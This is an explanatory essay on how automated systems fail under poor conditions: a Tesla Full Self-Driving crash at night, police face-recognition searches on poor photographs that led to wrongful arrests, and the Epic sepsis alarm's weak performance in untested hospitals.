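Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. Flares and cones marked the closure, and emergency vehicles were there with their lights flashing. Dashcams recorded the impact, and CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* describes the footage.

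The 22-year-old driver told investigators that his Tesla had been in Full Self-Driving (FSD) mode and that he had been asleep. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not independently confirmed that FSD was on at the moment of impact, and that the highway patrol had not released the car's model or software version. Having hit a police car, the driver had an obvious motive to blame the software, although admitting that he was asleep does little to excuse him. Investigators could use the car's data logs to determine whether FSD was on.

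It would also be premature to count Fairfield as a visibility case. Darkness, flares and flashing lights can be hard for cameras, but nobody has shown that they were the cause here. If the driver's account is true, FSD did not respond to a marked closure, and the driver-monitoring system did not wake him or stop the car in time. That system relies mainly on a cabin camera that watches the driver's face and eyes. Tesla's manual warns that this monitoring will not activate in poor light, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes. Darkness can therefore impair the cameras' view of both the road and the driver at the same time, which may weaken the fallback when it is most needed.

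On 21 November 2026, Tesla began sending version 15 of FSD to early-access customers, with a wide release planned for December. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring will work more often when drivers wear hats or sunglasses, but will be less strict when owners choose one of the faster driving styles. The notes also list better handling of speed in bad weather, but do not mention the degradation alert.

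The notes also list a 25-fold improvement in the critical intervention rate. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, citing Electrek, reports that Tesla did not disclose the absolute figures. If the number is right and critical interventions are a fair measure of dangerous errors, the gain would be very large. Suppose drivers used to miss 10% of such errors, and now stopped watching and missed all of them. The share of errors that got through would rise tenfold, but the number of errors would fall 25-fold, so harm would still drop by more than half for the same amount of driving.

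That calculation applies only in conditions where the system has improved. A 25-fold gain across all driving could come almost entirely from clear days, when most driving takes place. If the error rate in thick fog had stayed the same, an owner who once had to intervene every month, and now has to every two years, would drive into that fog with much less practice and probably less attention. Tesla has published no separate figure for glare, fog or dust.

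## Police face recognition with poor photographs

Police usually start a face recognition search with a poor photograph. They have days or weeks to question the result, whereas a driver has only seconds to react when fog obscures a Tesla's view mid-journey. Even so, police have arrested people whose main connection to a crime was that they looked like the person who committed it.

### How a face search works

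The picture of the unknown person is called the *probe*. Software finds the face in it and converts it into a *template*, a list of numbers that describes the face. It has already done the same for every photograph in a database. In the simplest design, it computes a similarity score between the probe's template and each stored template, then ranks the stored faces from highest score to lowest.

How much of that ranking the police see depends on the software's settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests these programs, describes two settings in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). With a *threshold*, the software returns only faces that score above a fixed value, and it may return none. Without a threshold, it returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, however low their scores. Police have historically searched without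 a threshold, which means that every face returned is wrong if the culprit is not in the database.

A failed search with a strict threshold therefore usually returns nothing, which is the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge wanted. Without a threshold, a failed search returns a full list with somebody at the top, just as a successful search does.

A threshold has to be very strict if the database is large. Florida's police share one that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs. It holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Suppose that the threshold lets through only one in a million comparisons between different people. When police search for someone who is not among the 40 million stored faces, the expected number of false candidates is

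40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40

For only one such search in a hundred to return a false candidate, the rate would have to be about one in four billion.

This arithmetic is a simplification because it treats all comparisons as independent and equally error-prone. NIST points out that some algorithms keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. False match rates also differ between groups of people. With good photographs, one algorithm's rate was about 1 in 16,000 between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

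A "93% match" is a similarity score on a scale chosen by the developer, not a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person. Some scales run from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000. The chance that a match is right also depends on how likely the culprit is to be in the database and how many other people in it score as high. Suppose that the culprit is in the database half the time and always scores at least 93, and that one in a million other faces also scores that high. In 100 searches of 40 million faces, 50 true candidates and about 4,000 false ones will score 93 or more, so only about 1% of these "matches" are right. With a database of 1,000 faces, more than 99% of the matches would be right.

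Very high scores can be wrong in practice too. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, a former security guard swore that the casino's system produced up to a dozen false alerts a day with a score of 100%. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the guard thought about half of all alerts were false. The casino's security director estimated about 10%.

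### What a poor photograph changes

The best programs are very accurate on good photographs. In a February 2023 NIST test with 12 million mugshots, software from Idemia, the company that supplies the Florida database, correctly matched 99.88% of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that the newest version of its software came first in most of NIST's scenarios and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than the 2025 version.

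The low error rates in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) do not carry over to a blurred still from a shop camera. The report attributed them to mostly excellent mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. According to NIST's 2025 slides, leading algorithms increasingly tolerate poor images, but these images still cause more misses, in which the search fails to find a person who is in the database. Whether they also cause more false matches depends on the algorithm, and researchers do not fully understand this effect. NIST does not have test images with every kind of defect.

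In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested how image quality affects face recognition, using computer-generated faces. They degraded the pictures step by step in five ways, including blur, low resolution and turned heads. They then used an open-source program with a fixed threshold to search for each picture in a database of 167 faces. Misses rose as the pictures got worse, especially with blur and low resolution. False matches were most common near the original quality and mostly fell as the pictures got worse, although low contrast or too much brightness could produce many.

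This suggests that a bad picture mostly makes a search come back empty, but the result depends on the threshold, and 167 faces include few lookalikes compared with 40 million. A search without a threshold returns a list of the same length however bad the picture is, but a worse picture makes the right person more likely to drop off the list and be replaced by a lookalike. An officer cannot see this partial degradation by looking at the list.

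NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often ranked first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to judge. *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) tested FaceNet, an older algorithm, on images with turned heads, glasses and masks, and found that the algorithm's accuracy fell to 63%.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

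On 2 November 2023, police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, answered a report that a man in a McDonald's had repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. They eventually arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers and says he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. Dillon is suing the city, two officers and the Jacksonville sheriff. The account below comes from the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Dillon on 13 July. The ACLU campaigns against police use of face recognition, and the complaint presents only Dillon's side. The court has yet to test its allegations at trial.

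Dillon's lawyers believe that an officer used a mobile phone to photograph the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen, and that police searched with those photographs instead of a copy of the video. The suspect's face was low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing a screen also adds glare and distorts colours. The lawyers allege that nobody checked whether the pictures were good enough to search with.

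On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which had run the search, emailed the investigating officer. The officer wrote in case notes that the photographs "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe that the email did not include the number of other candidates, their scores, or a warning that the result was only a lead.

The officer phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls saying that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. By his account, the officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon.

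In January 2024, more than two months after the incident, police showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of them Dillon's. She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. She wrote that she was 100% sure Dillon was the man. According to the complaint, police never showed the girl any photographs.

The officer also had evidence that pointed away from Dillon:

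- The manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, which would be odd for someone who lived 300 miles away.
- Number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county from 1 to 3 November. This is weaker evidence, because a visitor could have come in another car or missed the readers.
- Dillon had denied everything and described a scar that the officer could have looked for in the footage.

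The suspect also seems to have ordered his food online or through an app, so the restaurant may have had a name or a payment record. The lawyers believe police never asked for either.

The case was then inactive for six months. On 31 July 2024 the officer applied for an arrest warrant. The application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. The lawyers allege that it left out the contrary evidence and the poor quality of the pictures. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August, in front of his wife. Dillon spent the night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to raise bail, and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped all the charges on 24 October. The Jacksonville Beach police have said only that warrant requests go to the State Attorney's Office, which decides whether to proceed.

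### "A people problem"

The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office blames the police who used the result. In its response to Dillon's original complaint, quoted in Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office called the affair "a people problem". It said that results are never "matches", that officers must investigate independently, and that the officer was wrong to find probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest. Dillon's amended complaint no longer names the office as a defendant.

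The office has a good case. Its training materials warn about poor images, and the Jacksonville Beach police's written policy described results as strictly investigative leads. If the allegations are true, the officer ignored both the policy and the evidence. But the conditions made it likely that people would rely too heavily on the results. Someone passed on a score as a percentage "match" without including the rest of the list or mentioning the quality of the picture. The policy told officers to rely on the department's own determination of identity but did not say what would count as one, so an officer could easily think that a line-up would.

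A line-up is poor corroboration of a face search because the search has already picked out somebody who looks like the culprit. As an invented example, suppose that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 80% of the time. If police found an innocent suspect by some unrelated route, the witness might pick that person 10% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. The witness might pick an innocent lookalike from a face search 60% of the time, so being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and a candidate who starts at odds of 1 to 40 ends at 1 to 30. According to the ACLU complaint, police used such line-ups in more than half of the 15 US wrongful arrests known at the time.

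The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was looking for someone who had sold a stolen car in April 2025, and its face recognition search gave Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office replied that it is incorrect to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor, but the only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up.

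Better software would not have prevented every such arrest. Biometric Update reports that in another Jacksonville case, police arrested a man whom the search had correctly identified from two photographs. A sex offender had copied the photographs from the man's Facebook page to use on a dating app.

A case in North Dakota suggests that much depends on how police use a match. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* describes a lawsuit by Angela Lipps, whom US Marshals arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 over bank thefts in and around Fargo. Her lawyers allege that police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo's police went ahead, and Lipps was in custody for more than five months. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial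 recognition match* summarises the defence of the city and its detective. Both deny relying on the match alone, but the city concedes that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training in it.

In November 2026, a federal judge ruled in the case of a man arrested for cheque fraud in Kentucky that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) notes that the ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide whether the detective is liable.

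### The British dispute over the threshold

UK police make about 25,000 searches a month among roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), scientists tested the database's algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, on generally good photographs and about 180,000 stored images. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. With one, the results were:

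| Threshold | Person in database: found | Person absent: false candidate returned | Same, Black women | Same, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

At the 0.80 setting, searches for absent Black women returned a false candidate about 100 times as often as searches for absent white women. The sample included only 60 Black women, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the gap is far too large to be chance. The strictest setting removes the false candidates for everyone but misses 8% of the people who are present.

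Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that the council then ordered a stricter threshold, and the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

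The number of leads fell by three-quarters, but the number of useful leads may have fallen by much less. Suppose that real photographs were as good as those in the laboratory's test and that the council chose a threshold of 0.90. The algorithm would still have found 92% of the people who were in the database. At most 14 searches in 100 gave a true match after the change, so at most about 15 would have done so before it. At least 40 of the 42 leads lost per 100 searches would therefore have been false.

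Real photographs are often worse, however, and the laboratory warns that image quality can change scores. True matches from blurred pictures may score too low to pass a strict threshold. If so, the forces' complaint was partly justified. To find out, they would have had to check how many of the lost leads had proved correct.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police use now. The Home Office says the operational setting finds over 99% of people who are in the database, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. The real database is about a hundred times as large as the one in the test, so there are more chances for false matches. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing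 that nobody had told it about the bias earlier. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

Until then its main safeguard was human review. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence. This did not protect Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. In early 2026 police arrested him at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that officers held Choudhury for nearly ten hours, although he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day. Choudhury has a beard and says the suspect in the footage had no facial hair and looked about ten years younger. His photograph was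 in the database only because of an earlier wrongful arrest.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that the investigating officer had made a visual assessment after the match. The force may be right about the law, but its defence suggests that a visual check is a weak safeguard. An officer who compares two faces after software has matched them is prone to automation bias, and is checking the same resemblance that misled the software. A call to Choudhury's employer would have been a check that didn't depend on that resemblance.

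### Detroit's settlement

From 2019, Detroit police had a rule against relying on face recognition alone, but it did not prevent the 2023 arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The city adopted stricter rules because of a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested in January 2020 over a shop theft. An employee who had not witnessed the theft had picked Williams from a set of photographs.

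The settlement of June 2024 banned this practice. According to the ACLU of Michigan's list of its main terms, police may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone or on a line-up that directly follows one. They may hold a line-up only if independent and reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. The department must train officers in the technology's risks and audit its past cases, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition.

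BridgeDetroit reports that searches then fell to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. It puts the drop since 2023 at 91%, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The Detroit Police Department attributes the drop to the new rules and says its counts include searches the state police run for it. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches that broke policy in 2025 up to 21 December.

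In the harm model, the settlement reduces use, u, and probably the share of errors that police miss, m, but does not change the software's accuracy. Its effect on the number of unsolved crimes is unclear because the department has no figures on how often searches led to an arrest or conviction. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. The department still defends the software as a useful source of leads.

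### What the arrest count leaves out

Some evidence suggests that face recognition helps police. Wilding and Boffey report that after the UK database got a new algorithm in 2021, Home Office tests found seven times as many correct matches. London's Metropolitan Police made 64 arrests from eight deployments of live cameras in Croydon in early 2024. In Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, a police director says that the same number of officers would have made far fewer arrests without the technology. But live cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, which is a different task from searching millions of photographs for one face, and not every arrest leads to a conviction.

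Cuellar and colleagues also argue that face recognition is more accurate than many older forensic methods, even with poor pictures. For good images, they cite a false positive rate of 0.0001%, compared with 0.1% for fingerprint comparison, though they note that critics have questioned the studies behind such figures. If 0.0001% is the rate per comparison, it matches the one-in-a-million rate that produced 40 false candidates in the Florida example. A method that compares two faces very accurately can still produce many false leads when police compare one face with millions.

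The number of known wrongful arrests in the United States has kept rising. Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, listed 14 in April 2026, and Dillon's lawyers counted 15 in July. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that a face search led police to them. British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the national database as of November 2025, but police arrested Choudhury soon afterwards.

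The risk of a search is hard to judge from the 16 known wrongful arrests without knowing how many searches police made. If US police searched as often as British police, they would make about 2.1 million searches in seven years, and 16 wrongful arrests would be one for about every 130,000 searches. Detroit accounts for three of the known cases. If its police made about 100 searches a year from 2019 to 2023, the rate was one for about every 170. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 800, and both rest on guesses about the number of searches. Even a reliable rate would need to be weighed against the crimes that searches helped to solve and compared with the wrongful arrests that police make by other methods.

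The count is also a poor measure of the effect of bad photographs. Some of the false matches may have come from good photographs. In the Fargo case, Lipps's lawyers allege that police searched with the picture on a fake identity card. Bad photographs also cause misses more reliably than any other error. A miss leaves the culprit free and adds to the count only if police arrest a lookalike instead.

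## A sepsis alarm in hospitals where it had not been tested

Hundreds of US hospitals switched on a sepsis alarm before any independent researcher had published a test of it. The alarm shows doctors a score between 0 and 100, which looks the same whether or not the alarm works on their hospital's patients. Doctors therefore can't see the problem in the score the way a driver can see fog or a police officer can see that a photograph is blurred.

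### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that common signs such as fever and a fast heartbeat resemble those of other conditions. Doctors need to start treating sepsis early with antibiotics and fluids. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% rise in deaths.

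Epic Systems sells the electronic patient record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released a model that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 to 20 minutes. The first version gives each piece of information a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. When a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

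The model came with the records software, so a hospital could switch it on without testing it on its own patients. Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, started using the model first and tested it later, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*.

### What Michigan found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%.

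The study's main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. The Michigan researchers measured 0.63, while Epic's own documents listed 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

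An AUC does not tell a hospital how many alerts to expect, because that depends on the threshold. Michigan used a threshold of 6. Scaled to 1,000 hospital stays and rounded, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sepsis cases that the alarm catches, here 22 of 66, or 33%. *Predictive value* is the share of alerts that are right, here 22 of 181, or 12%. The 819 patients without an alert were only slightly less likely to develop sepsis than patients overall (5.4% compared with 6.6%).

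Doctors had already noticed many of the 22 cases the alarm caught. Only about 5 of the 22 patients had not received antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the alarm missed still got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 18 who did not. The alarm therefore flagged roughly 5 of the 23 patients whom doctors were slow to treat, out of 181 patients it flagged in total.

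As with Tesla's visibility alerts, the share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common the condition is. At a hospital where 3% of patients developed sepsis instead of 6.6%, only about 6% of alerts would be correct if the alarm had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

### Why the figures differed

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use in different ways. It had also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, although it was meant to help them recognise it sooner.

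The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the patient's score. If the patient does have sepsis, the higher score may be counted as a successful prediction by the model, even though the doctor suspected sepsis first. Researchers call this *label leakage*.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the timing of the scores mattered in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. It used each patient's highest score up to three points in time. The last row of the table counts only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders might mean they suspected sepsis.

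| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

About 5% of the patients developed sepsis, so an alert that came before doctors acted gave them almost no information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes the model as no better than a coin toss at that stage.

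The last row may make the alarm look slightly worse than it is. Records contain less information early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. A patient who never needs treatment also has a whole stay in which to reach a high score, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours before doctors act. But an alarm has to work in those few hours to warn doctors of sepsis they don't already suspect.

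Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each side measured success, rather than from Michigan's patients being unusual. With the most generous way of counting, the model scored 0.87 at Michigan, higher than Epic's own figures.

Researchers who compared nine hospitals found that the Epic sepsis model did worse where sepsis, cancer or having several illnesses was more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

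A model can also get worse at a hospital where it once worked, as patients, treatments and records change. This is called distribution shift over time. *AI Gone Astray* (2022), a technical supplement to an investigation by the health news site STAT, tested its own imitations of commercial sepsis models on a public set of patient records. One that used the same kinds of information as Epic's model fell over a decade from an AUC of 0.729 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. It was not Epic's model itself, and only some of the imitations got worse.

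### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic disputed the 2021 study. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning that should come before real use. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed.

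The threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Changing the threshold would not have changed the AUC, which covers every threshold. Epic's point about tuning is fairer, but in making it Epic also concedes that a hospital should not simply switch the model on. The 183 patients are the 5 per 1,000 mentioned above. Staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one. Some hospitals might accept that workload for a disease this dangerous, if staff kept responding to the alerts.

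Many hospitals did not test the alarm before using it. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the model sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the hospitals overused the alarm by relying on it untested, and the doctors responded with disuse.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of the alarm that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. Epic recommends doing this before clinical use, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. Epic also adopted an international definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, which it said had not existed when it developed the first version (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

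In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
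|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first responded, depending on the site.

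The thresholds show why local testing still matters. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, and staff would have seen no sign of the mistake on the screen. The table also shows that a hospital with a higher AUC can have a lower predictive value. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

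The last row depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. If those patients count as missed, the alarm caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases.

The study may also overstate the alarm's accuracy because the alarm was already in use. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, which can then make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this effect in their 2026 study by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version arrived, and found no significant change.

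The definition may also be late in marking the onset of sepsis. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3. Sepsis is probably easier to spot in a written case than on a busy ward, but a model trained to predict that later time may learn to warn too late.

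By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a review of published tests found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies in the review concerned its first-generation models, which is a good defence of the new version but not of the old one.

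### Testing on local patients

Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues first matched the model's inputs to the hospitals' records, then trained it on about 250,000 earlier patient encounters. From March to August 2024 they ran it in *silent mode*, in which the software calculates and stores scores without showing them to doctors. This avoids the problem that alerts doctors see can influence the orders that later define sepsis, and so help make the predictions come true.

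In 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis the researchers used. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a positive predictive value of 11%. It did better in the emergency department than in intensive care. When the researchers repeated Kamran and colleagues' check, excluding scores recorded after the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture did not lower the AUC for Sepsis-3, but excluding those recorded after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. Some of the model's apparent accuracy therefore still seemed to depend on what doctors had already done.

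A silent test can also mislead if researchers score it badly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version of Epic's sepsis model, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They first used a common method that gives each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, but doctors on a ward do not know when sepsis will begin, so they cannot pick out those eight hours.

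The researchers then tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. When they simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later true ones. Wong and colleagues had recommended muting in their 2026 study, but this result suggests that hospitals may have to choose between tiring their staff and losing useful warnings.

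The hourly method is strict because it compares patients only at the same hour of their stay. Most sepsis began soon after arrival, but raising more alerts early on does not improve the model's score under this method. Training on local patients would probably also have improved the result. Even so, the hourly figures are closer to what a doctor experiences when an alert appears.

### Watching for decline

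An alarm that performs well on its first day may perform worse two years later. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their silent test and found no decline, but the test lasted less than six months.

Weekly checks work for a hospital group that sees about 240 sepsis cases a week. The group's two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases in 24 weeks, or about two a week each. Measuring a sensitivity of around 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 cases. A hospital this small would need about ten months to collect them, and a serious decline in sensitivity could go unnoticed for most of that time. Small hospitals could pool their results, but an average across several hospitals might hide a problem at one of them.

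Hospitals can count alerts quickly because they don't have to wait for diagnoses. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic model's alerts to investigate nurses' reports that there were too many. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Shift Happens* makes the stronger claim that the pandemic made the model ineffective by changing the mix of patients. A sudden rise in alerts is a good reason to investigate, but it can also mean that more patients are seriously ill. A steady number of alerts doesn't show that the alarm is working, since it could be flagging the wrong patients.

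A decline in the alarm's performance is also harder to measure once doctors can see the alerts. If they respond by treating patients earlier, they change the data that the hospital would use to check the alarm. Wong and colleagues note in a 2026 study that this problem has no standard solution.

### US rules

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports medical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must, for example, let professionals review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, set out its current reading of the law in January 2026.

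*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), lists software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raise an alarm as a device function, which FDA regulates. The officials argue that automation bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information. But the guidance itself, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), states that such documents generally do not create legally enforceable duties.

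On 30 April 2026 the FDA cleared a sepsis alarm from Bayesian Health, a company that originated at Johns Hopkins University. The clearance document, FDA (2026), says that the device is an aid and must not be the only factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis. It also says that the company has not validated the device for children, maternity patients, patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or trauma patients who are not yet stable. This list partly defines the conditions the device was designed for and warns hospitals about those patients. It cannot replace local testing, because a list of excluded groups cannot capture differences like those between Michigan and Emory.

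### Whether sepsis alarms help patients

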